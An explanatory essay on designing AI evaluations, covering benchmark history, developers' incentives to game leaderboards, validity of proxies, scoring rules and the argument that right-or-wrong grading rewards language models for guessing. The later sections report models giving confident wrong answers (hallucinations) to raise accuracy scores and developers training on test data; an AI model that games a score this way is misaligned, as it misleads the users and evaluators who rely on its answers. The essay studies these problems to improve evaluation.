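# Designing AI evaluations: statistics, incentives and effects on research and society

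## What an evaluation is and how developers respond to it

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about how an AI system performs or behaves. Some evaluations are open-ended, as when experts try to provoke a system into harmful answers or a company watches for faults after release. Others, such as benchmarks, resemble exams. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which people use to compare systems. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by their results. Companies that build AI systems know that buyers, investors and governments read these results, so the design of an evaluation affects what they build. The study of evaluation design uses statistics to work out what people can conclude from a score, and economics to understand how people behave when they are rewarded for scores.

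### A small benchmark

Suppose a school authority wants to know which language model (a system that generates text, like those behind chatbots) would make the best maths tutor for twelve-year-olds. It writes 100 word problems, each with one numerical answer, and has every model solve them. The authority is the designer, and the companies that submit models are the developers. The target is what the designer wants to know, which is how much pupils would learn from each model. The proxy is the quantity that stands in for the target, in this case the share of problems a model answers correctly. The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. Here it is accuracy, so a model with 78 right answers scores 78%.

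The 100 problems are the test set. The training set is the data a model learns from, and traditionally the two never overlap. In the past, a designer would have supplied both, perhaps 5,000 solved problems for training and 100 unseen ones for testing. A modern language model first learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. It then goes through post-training, in which the developer uses selected examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and handle particular kinds of task well. This makes post-training a convenient stage for training a model to do well on a particular test.

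### How shared test sets came to settle arguments

Benchmarks began as tests of computer hardware that helped buyers choose between products, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). AI researchers worked without them for a long time. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and sent his data to colleagues, but the practice faded. The older language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a field in which everybody knew each other and DARPA, the American defence research agency, supplied "patient money" without asking for deliverables. Researchers showed toy demonstrations, and one interviewee recalled that the performance metric was amazement that a machine could do the task at all.

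Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe researchers who promised machine translation or object recognition within a few years and never came close. One 1966 project asked students to build a significant part of a visual system over a summer. After funders lost patience and made deep cuts, DARPA's staff still had no way to tell whether anything had improved. In the late 1980s they responded with the Common Task Framework, which gave competitors a well-defined problem and shared data, then scored them on data they had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as its main promoters. Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, stressed "objective performance evaluation".

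The linguist Mark Liberman said at a 2011 AAAS meeting that the scheme began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to communicate. It also made hill climbing possible, since a researcher could try a change, score it the same day, keep it if the score rose, and try another. The Linguistic Data Consortium grew up to supply the data. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) dates the consortium to 1992. One of the interviewed researchers summed up DARPA's attitude after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001 as "show me the metrics".

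Machine learning as a whole adopted the same practice. Splitting data into a training part and a test part was already common, as Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht point out in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but having everybody reuse the same split was new. Researchers tested their methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until accuracy reached about 99.87% and the scores could no longer separate better methods from worse ones. ImageNet was much harder. Competitors had to assign photographs to 1,000 classes, and an entry counted as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. Researchers had argued for decades over whether neural networks were a serious approach, and this result did more to end the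 argument than any theory had. Computer vision then turned to neural networks.

Language-model benchmarks kept the common test but dropped the shared training data that used to accompany it. Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* defines a common task by both a formal metric and shared training data. When all competitors learn from the same data, a difference in score points to a difference in method. Developers of language models each gather their own data, and outsiders can seldom tell what is in it. Hardt, who directs a department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder.

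Training on the test task means preparing a model for a benchmark's kind of task without using its actual questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) lists this practice separately from leaked test data. One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test, which restores part of what the old framework supplied. This requires suitable training data, which *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes is often missing. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has no official training set, and the training data for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly covers reading comprehension.

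### The designer moves first

The designer of an evaluation first commits to the tasks, the metric and what to publish. Developers then read these rules and decide how to allocate their engineers, data and computing power. Once the scores come out, other people act on them. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, found that static benchmarks are used in decisions to release models, in marketing, in procurement guidelines and in public policy. Developers anticipate the rewards from these uses when they allocate their resources.

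Developers also decide which scores the public sees. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer.

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and followers respond after seeing the move, so the leader has reason to work out their response in advance. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats the benchmark designer as the leader and the developers as followers who compete with one another. Each developer has a model of unknown latent quality, meaning underlying ability, and can inflate the model's score by spending on improvements specific to the benchmark, a practice known informally as "benchmaxxing".

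A developer's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other participants do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, where no participant would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two developers, North and South, have equally good models that would each score 76% on the maths benchmark, and each has one month of engineering time to spend. Drilling the model on word problems for that month would add 8 points, while making its explanations clearer would add only 2 but help pupils far more. The school authority will buy the model with the higher score and toss a coin if they tie.

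| | South improves explanations | South drills |
|---|---|---|
| **North improves explanations** | 78% each; coin toss | South wins, 84% to 78% |
| **North drills** | North wins, 84% to 78% | 84% each; coin toss |

North and South each do better by drilling, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to drill. Each company then has the same even chance of winning the contract as if both had worked on explanations, but the scores are higher and the pupils get a worse tutor.

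A designer who anticipates how developers will respond can have teachers mark the explanations and count those marks for half the total. Drilling still adds 8 points to the numerical half but nothing to the explanation half, while work on explanations adds 2 points to the numerical half and, say, 10 to the explanation half. Averaged over the two halves, drilling adds 4 points and work on explanations adds 6, so both developers switch to explanations.

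The example assumes the designer knows exactly what a month of each kind of work will yield. A real designer has to guess, and developers differ in what they can improve with little effort. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies that difference, examining when a common test leads different kinds of developers to build similar models and when they specialise instead.

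### Four reasons a score can mislead

The drilling example is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. People now cite the law for almost any disappointing benchmark, and so confuse four different faults, two of which can occur even when nobody is aiming at the measure.

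Chance is one possible cause of a gap between two scores. Suppose North's model gets 78 problems right and South's gets 74, before either company has prepared for the test. Two models that each had a 76% chance of solving every problem, with independent answers, would differ by four points or more in over half of such tests, so the authority has learned almost nothing about which model is better.

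A poor proxy is a separate matter. A model can reach the right number through an explanation that no twelve-year-old could follow, and it gets full marks. More problems of the same kind would measure the wrong thing more precisely. (Psychologists discuss this under the name of validity.)

Goodhart's law properly describes a shift of effort towards the proxy. After a month of drilling, the models solve more word problems, including ones they have never seen, and no company has broken a rule. But a high score now partly reflects the drilling rather than general capability, so it predicts less about what pupils will learn than it did before.

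Finally, cheating means that a developer obtains the 100 problems with their answers and trains the model on them, so that it can recite answers it could not work out. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination, and it can also happen by accident, when the problems are on a web page that a developer's software collects. The developer is less to blame in that case, but the score is just as inflated. Baack and colleagues treat training on a test's contents as a more severe form of optimising for a benchmark than exploiting knowledge of how the test works.

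A designer can separate some of these faults by writing 100 new problems of the same type. A lead that came from chance will often shrink or reverse, and a score that came from memorised answers will fall. The new problems won't reveal a poor proxy or shifted effort, because they measure the same proxy as the old ones. To find those faults, the authority would have to check directly whether pupils are learning. Timing helps to tell the two apart. A poor proxy misleads from the first day, while shifted effort appears after the benchmark becomes important, as scores gradually rise faster than learning.

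### Why benchmarks worked anyway, and what they may have cost

By these standards, machine learning's public test sets should have failed, because researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years, while statisticians advised keeping test data locked away. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the standard complaints about benchmarks, including narrow research goals, gaming, and results that transfer poorly to the real world. In an essay based on the book, he accepts all of these complaints but still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks have in some sense worked, since competition on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. The field lacks an explanation of why they have worked.

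Hardt's own account rests on the observation that model rankings carry over to new data better than scores do. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original method in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy dropped by more than a tenth, but the models stayed in much the same order. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could, keeping only its scale and number of classes. People had carefully checked ImageNet's labels, whereas the ImageNot researchers took images from a noisy web crawl only because the text around them matched a class, according to the group's overview *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on the new dataset from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors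 by a similar relative margin. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence for the ImageNet era. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the comparison covered six designs, which can be ranked in 720 different orders, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. However, the designs appeared over several years and had sizeable gaps in performance, which made them easier to rank than close rivals. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the claim about rankings, but they also report that the gains between models shrank once experts allowed an image to have several correct labels.

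The larger limit is that every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, a condition that language-model benchmarks no longer require. Hardt says that unequal preparation threatens today's rankings. He adds that entering some weak models can change the order at the top of benchmarks that combine many tasks. Even a correct ranking is no help for some purposes. For example, a school authority deciding whether *any* of the models is good enough for its pupils needs a score it can trust.

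Critics are concerned about the ideas that never reach the leaderboard. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later proves decisive for another. They argue that research ideas can work the same way if they survive the years in which they look uncompetitive, but that a field that judges nearly everything by benchmark scores doesn't support them through those years. Their best example is the neural network. In the late 1990s, a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on benchmarks, and most of the field switched to it, while a few researchers carried on with networks. Lotfi and colleagues therefore reply that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted" when its defenders cite the successes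 of deep learning.

They are more worried about the next evaluations, which will test whether a system is safe or aligned with human values. Whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is asking, but judging safety or alignment requires standards that people have yet to agree on. The decades of experience that built trust in capability benchmarks do not carry over to these tests.

Hardt's evidence and the critics' evidence mostly address different questions. ImageNot shows that the designs which succeeded on ImageNet were better in some general way, but it leaves out ideas that researchers dropped for scoring badly, so it cannot show that nothing good was lost. The critics admit that they cannot identify the lost ideas either, and that computing costs and the dominance of industry have also helped to narrow research. Their best example also partly supports benchmarks, because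 a benchmark result, AlexNet's in 2012, brought neural networks back. By then the field's detour away from them had lasted well over a decade, and nobody can say how much of it was due to benchmarks and how much to slow hardware and scarce data.

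## Choosing what to measure

A designer can choose a measure in four steps: name the decision the result will inform, state the target, pick a proxy, and write down what the proxy leaves out. Many designers skip the second step. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test, with little or no explicit definition of the target.

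Choosing what to measure starts with the decision the evaluation will inform, because different decisions need different evidence. Developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, while firms that adopt AI want to know whether it can take over particular tasks. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that both groups call their work "capability evaluations".

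The school authority has to decide which tutor to buy for next year's twelve-year-olds, so its target can be quite specific: how much more maths a pupil knows after a year with the tutor than after a year without it. The 100 word problems are a cheap proxy for this. They don't test whether the explanations are clear, whether the tutor spots the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, whether pupils think for themselves or copy, or whether weak readers can follow. The authority should check these things some other way. Developers are also most likely to cut back on them.

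Even taken together, a field's benchmarks can leave large gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the law, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

### Testing whether the proxy fits the target

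Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the designer wanted to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. Their example is WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. An engineer can use its scores to track progress in methods, but an official choosing a forecasting model needs scores that reflect the consequences of acting on a wrong forecast.

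*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of validity that a designer can test. Content validity is whether the questions represent everything that matters about the target. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that searches benchmarks for questions relevant to a given use, revealed a similar gap in programming, where the questions are heavily skewed towards Python.

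Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a leaderboard by how well a system's rank on it predicts its rank on new cases. The easiest way to test this is to split an existing benchmark at random and compare the systems' ranks on the parts, but this test is so mild that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". The authority could run a stronger test by trying several tutors in real classes and checking whether students learn more from the higher-scoring ones. This is slow and expensive, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that designers rarely check benchmarks against results in actual use.

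Comparing benchmarks with one another takes fewer resources. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with unreliable or saturated results, and compared the rankings on the rest. Tests of the same ability mostly agreed. But reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as well as they did with one another, so a high "reasoning" score isn't evidence of reasoning in particular. Tests of the same safety concept often disagreed, with some correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

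Their most worrying case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. One question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests.

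Desai and colleagues accept that weak agreement among safety tests may mean only that a word like "bias" covers several different things. Strong agreement can also mislead, since two tests may agree merely because bigger models do better on both. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the underlying abilities researchers extract from many benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences ability, and ability plus measurement error produces the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that ignored measurement error. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks for frontier AI. For a purchase, the predictive test should count for more, since the authority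 cares about learning and not about the structure of ability.

Few designers do much of this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers presenting these benchmarks, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers also examined GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the authority's, and judged it generally valid for school maths. Because the problems also demand reading comprehension and arithmetic, the reviewers wanted a clearer argument from anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

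### When stronger rewards do harm

Even a valid proxy covers only part of the target, so Goodhart's law can still apply when people are rewarded for it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the standard economic account of this problem. One of its examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

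Let e₁ be a developer's effort on the measured task, solving word problems, and e₂ its effort on the unmeasured one, clear explanations. Suppose effort costs the developer

C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + ½e₁e₂.

The last term makes the tasks compete, because work on one makes extra work on the other more expensive. The benchmark brings the developer a reward of w for each unit of e₁. Each unit of e₂ brings in 1 whatever the benchmark does, say because some parents notice good explanations and subscribe. The developer chooses its efforts to maximise we₁ + e₂ − C. It raises each effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so

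w = e₁ + ½e₂ and 1 = e₂ + ½e₁.

Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (4w − 2)/3 and e₂ = (4 − 2w)/3 when the reward w is between ½ and 2. Suppose also that society values the work at e₁ + 3e₂, so a unit of explanation is worth three times as much as a unit of problem-solving.

| Reward w | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ | Value to society | Cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
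| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.63 |

When the reward rises from 1 to 1.8, the developer works harder in total and its benchmark score goes up, but value falls from 2.67 to 2.13. This follows from rearranging the second equation as e₂ = 1 − ½e₁, which means that each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. Society gains 1 from the extra measured work but loses 1.5, because a unit of unmeasured work is worth 3. With this cost function, a higher reward lowers value whenever the unmeasured task is worth more than twice as much as the measured one.

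Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best reward. Its numerator is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. In the example, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so no positive reward is worth paying. The denominator grows with the noise in the measure and with the agent's dislike of risk, so the reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier, even if rewarding it displaces no other work.

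But the reward should be stronger if C₁₂ is negative, which means that work on one task helps with the other, as when cleaner training data improves both answers and explanations. The case for a weak reward also depends on something other than the benchmark rewarding the neglected work. If no parent noticed explanations, the developer would put no effort into them whatever the reward for problem-solving, so the authority might as well reward problem-solving generously. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract, but they assume an agent who will do some work without being paid extra for it.

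AI developers partly fit that assumption, because they have paying customers who notice some of what benchmarks miss. Putting less weight on a leaderboard would therefore probably shift effort towards what customers value. I expect much less benefit where the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or appears only years later. In those cases, the designer has to measure the missing task or hide which tasks will count.

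### When a scoring rule can favour real improvement

Adding a second measure can help, because good work may then raise both. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is enough to encourage useful work. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, some useful and some gaming. The evaluator sees only the measured results and can combine them into a score using any rule in which better results never lower the score.

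Suppose the authority now measures both correct answers and teachers' marks for explanations. A unit of effort spent on real teaching ability raises each measure by 2 points. A unit spent on drilling raises only the answer score, by 3 points, and a unit spent on a polished style that impresses markers raises only the marks, also by 3. Gaming is therefore the faster way to raise either measure alone, but real improvement takes less effort when the developer wants to raise both. One unit of it adds 2 points to each measure, while gaming needs ⅔ of a unit of drilling and ⅔ of a unit of polish, or 1⅓ units in all, to do the same.

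The authority still has to choose suitable weights. If only answers count, drilling earns 3 points per unit and real improvement earns 2. With equal weights, real improvement still earns 2, but either kind of gaming earns only 1.5. Real improvement earns more than either kind of gaming whenever the weight on answers is between one third and two thirds. But if each kind of gaming yielded 5 points per unit, a developer could match a unit of real improvement with ⅖ of a unit of each kind, or ⅘ of a unit in total, and no weights would help.

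Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison always determines whether a scoring rule can work. A rule can get the agent to put its whole budget into an activity if and only if no mix of other activities achieves at least the same results for less effort. They also prove that if any rule of the permitted kind works, a simple weighted sum works too. If no choice of weights works, a different formula won't help, so the designer should look for a new measure that real improvement raises but gaming doesn't.

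Because the budget is fixed in this model, doubling every reward changes nothing, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it would increase effort. The more doubtful assumption for AI is that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each measure. Developers know this far better than designers do, and they keep finding easier ways to game the measures, so weights that work now may stop working within a year. Sometimes developers don't fully understand the rule used to judge them either, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to agents in that position.

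### Rewarding the difference a provider makes

A provider can also improve its results by choosing whom to serve. After New York's health department published hospitals' death rates, severely ill patients fared much worse, because hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier ones, a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues found. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from this case and proposes rewarding providers for the difference between what happened to patients and what would have happened without treatment.

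In a hypothetical hospital with 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones, surgery raises survival from 97% to 98% for the mild cases and from 30% to 60% for the severe ones.

| Measure | Treat mild cases only | Treat severe cases only | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival of treated patients | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Average gain per treated patient | 1 point | 30 points | 15.5 points |
| Total lives saved | 1 | 30 | 31 |

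A hospital judged on average survival has a reason to turn away severe cases. Judging it on average gain, which is survival with treatment minus survival without it, removes that reason, but the hospital can still raise its average by turning away mild cases who would benefit a little. Of the three measures, only total gain rewards the hospital for treating everyone who would benefit. Wang and colleagues tested the measures on outcomes they had modelled from 300 cases of colic in horses. Rewarding total gain achieved all of the possible benefit, compared with about a twentieth for average gain and none for average survival.

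The proof requires an unbiased estimate of what would have happened without treatment. To rank providers, going untreated must also mean the same thing whichever provider a patient would have used, and the evaluator must adjust for the number and mix of patients, or big hospitals will rank higher because of their size. Providers may also know things about patients that the evaluator doesn't. The resulting loss is at most twice the average gap between the provider's best prediction of the untreated outcome and the evaluator's. Partial information doesn't always help. In data from a stroke trial, adjusting for age and sex gave worse results than adjusting for nothing.

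Developers can't pick easy cases on a fixed benchmark, because every model gets the same questions, but they can when the evidence comes from real use. For example, a company that advertises the average exam results of pupils who use its AI tutor can raise that average by selling to strong schools. The school authority could instead draw lots to decide which classes get the tutor, so that the developer doesn't choose the pupils and the other classes serve as a comparison. Without a lottery, the assumptions behind a comparison look shaky, because pupils without the company's tutor may use another chatbot at home, and a developer with access to usage logs knows more about its pupils than the authority does.

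### Metrics that only the developer knows about

All of this assumes that the designer knows what their measures omit. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, consider an evaluator who doesn't know that a useful metric exists, and ask when the agent being evaluated would reveal it.

Suppose the authority pays North to adapt its tutor to individual schools. Each adaptation is worth £11,000 to the authority and costs North £2,000, £4,000, £8,000 or £9,000, with equal probability. North knows each school's cost and accepts any job whose price covers it. The authority knows only the probabilities, and its best single price is £4,000. At that price, North accepts the two cheaper kinds of school and makes an average profit of £500 per school offered.

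North also knows that the schools that cost £8,000 or £9,000 are those with many pupils still learning the language of instruction. If it reveals this, the authority will offer £9,000 for those schools and still pay £4,000 for the rest. North's average profit rises to £750, and the authority also gains because every school gets a tutor. But suppose the £2,000 schools are those that already have digital lesson plans. If North reveals that, the authority will cut its price for them to £2,000 and North's profit will disappear, so North doesn't reveal it.

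Wang and colleagues prove that the pattern holds more widely, under certain conditions on costs and the value of the task. Agents want to reveal metrics that identify their most difficult tasks and conceal metrics that identify their easiest. Sometimes an agent that would otherwise conceal a metric will agree to reveal a version with random errors added, which leaves both sides better off.

In the model, the evaluator can verify a metric once she hears of it and pays more for harder work. The agent can't lie, and decides whether to reveal the metric before knowing its value in the case at hand. A procurement contract can come close to these conditions, but a public leaderboard doesn't, because it gives no extra credit for difficulty and developers can run a test privately before deciding whether to mention it. Baack and colleagues' finding that most highlighted benchmarks appear in only one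 developer's announcements is consistent with developers selecting benchmarks this way, though they may also be serving different markets. A designer who asks developers to suggest metrics can reduce the problem by having them agree, before anyone runs the test, to publish the results.

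## Choosing how answers are scored

Once the questions are ready, the designer has to decide how many points to give each kind of answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". This rule doesn't suit a maths tutor, because a twelve-year-old who gets a confident wrong explanation is usually worse off than one whose tutor admits to not knowing and suggests asking the teacher.

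### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose models A and B can both solve 70 of the authority's 100 problems. A guesses at the other 30 and gets 6 right, while B abstains from answering them. A scores higher on accuracy, 76 to 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and B gave none. If the authority takes off 3 points for each error, A falls to 76 − 72 = 4 and B stays at 70.

The right penalty depends on how sure the authority wants a model to be before it answers. Call that level of confidence t. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to earn

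p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Right-or-wrong grading sets t at zero, so any guess with some chance of success pays. A's guesses succeeded one time in five, and a penalty of just over a quarter of a point would have been enough to make them unprofitable.

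### Asking for a probability

Abstention is a crude signal of confidence, because a model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure. The authority could instead ask each model to give the probability that its answer is right, and score that number too. A scoring rule is called proper if a model does best, on average, by reporting its actual confidence.

The Brier score is the best-known example. If the model states probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Suppose the model really believes the probability is p. Its expected penalty is

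p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when q = p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its actual confidence. A model that is 60% sure but states 90% raises that penalty by 0.09.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a model that is 60% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it reports 60%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%.

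The logarithmic score is also proper. A model scores ln q when it is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, and its expected score peaks where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again means q = p. The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize wrong answers given with certainty. A model that states 100% and is wrong loses 1 point under the Brier score but an infinite amount under the logarithmic score, so one such error would put it last regardless of its other answers.

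Neither rule measures knowledge by itself. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect Brier score. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports a calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual success and has the same weakness. The authority can fix this by giving a point for each right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If a model states its true probability p of being right, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it can raise its score by finding an answer more likely to be right as well as by reporting its confidence accurately.

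This combined rule is closely related to the abstention rule. Suppose the authority gave 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error, and averaged the results over every t from 0 to 1. A model that answered whenever its confidence exceeded t would get the same score as under the combined rule, apart from a change of scale. The choice between the two rules is therefore mostly practical, and depends on whether the people using the answers can make use of a stated probability. A twelve-year-old can do little with "83% sure", but an engineer can feed that probability into other software.

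### Does grading cause hallucination?

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that initial training on text produces them and that benchmark grading then helps them persist. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their statistical argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. They consider a collection that is half true statements and half random false ones, and sort it by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, minus corrections that are usually small. A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will therefore write invented ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

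The proof leads to a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since those appear in the text many times.

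The theorem depends on what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Vempala, had no real notion of truth, because it counted a model trained on Wikipedia as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. The newer proof assumes a fixed division between valid and false statements, which suits questions about birthdays better than requests for biographies. It also covers only models that have just finished their initial training, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so it can't explain why hallucinations survive post-training, when developers try to remove them. Nor does it apply to a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", which would never hallucinate.

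The paper attributes this to grading. The researchers examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The partial exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking partly depends on which models happen to suit it, since a harsh penalty favours models that answer only when confident and a mild one favours models that guess more. If the question states the penalty, a model can adjust when it answers, so the same model can be best at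 every penalty level.

A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, usual instructions | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, usual instructions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer, usual instructions | 2.6% | 63.2% |
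| Right, when told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 21.8% |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy once the instructions made clear that guessing carried no penalty.

The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of zero, though, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain there didn't come from abstaining. With a 1-point penalty, the original check helped even when the questions didn't mention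 the penalty, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the change in incentives therefore seems to come from penalising errors, and stating the penalty mainly makes the contest fairer.

### Objections and adoption

The experiment shows which version of a model a scoring rule would favour, but not how much hallucination would disappear if benchmarks changed. Grading also isn't the only pressure on developers. Many models learn from human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour long answers. Kalai and colleagues can reply that developers already have methods that reduce hallucination, and that accuracy scores discourage them from using them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that some developers also train on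 benchmarks such as GSM8K, in which case the scoring rule directly trains the model to guess.

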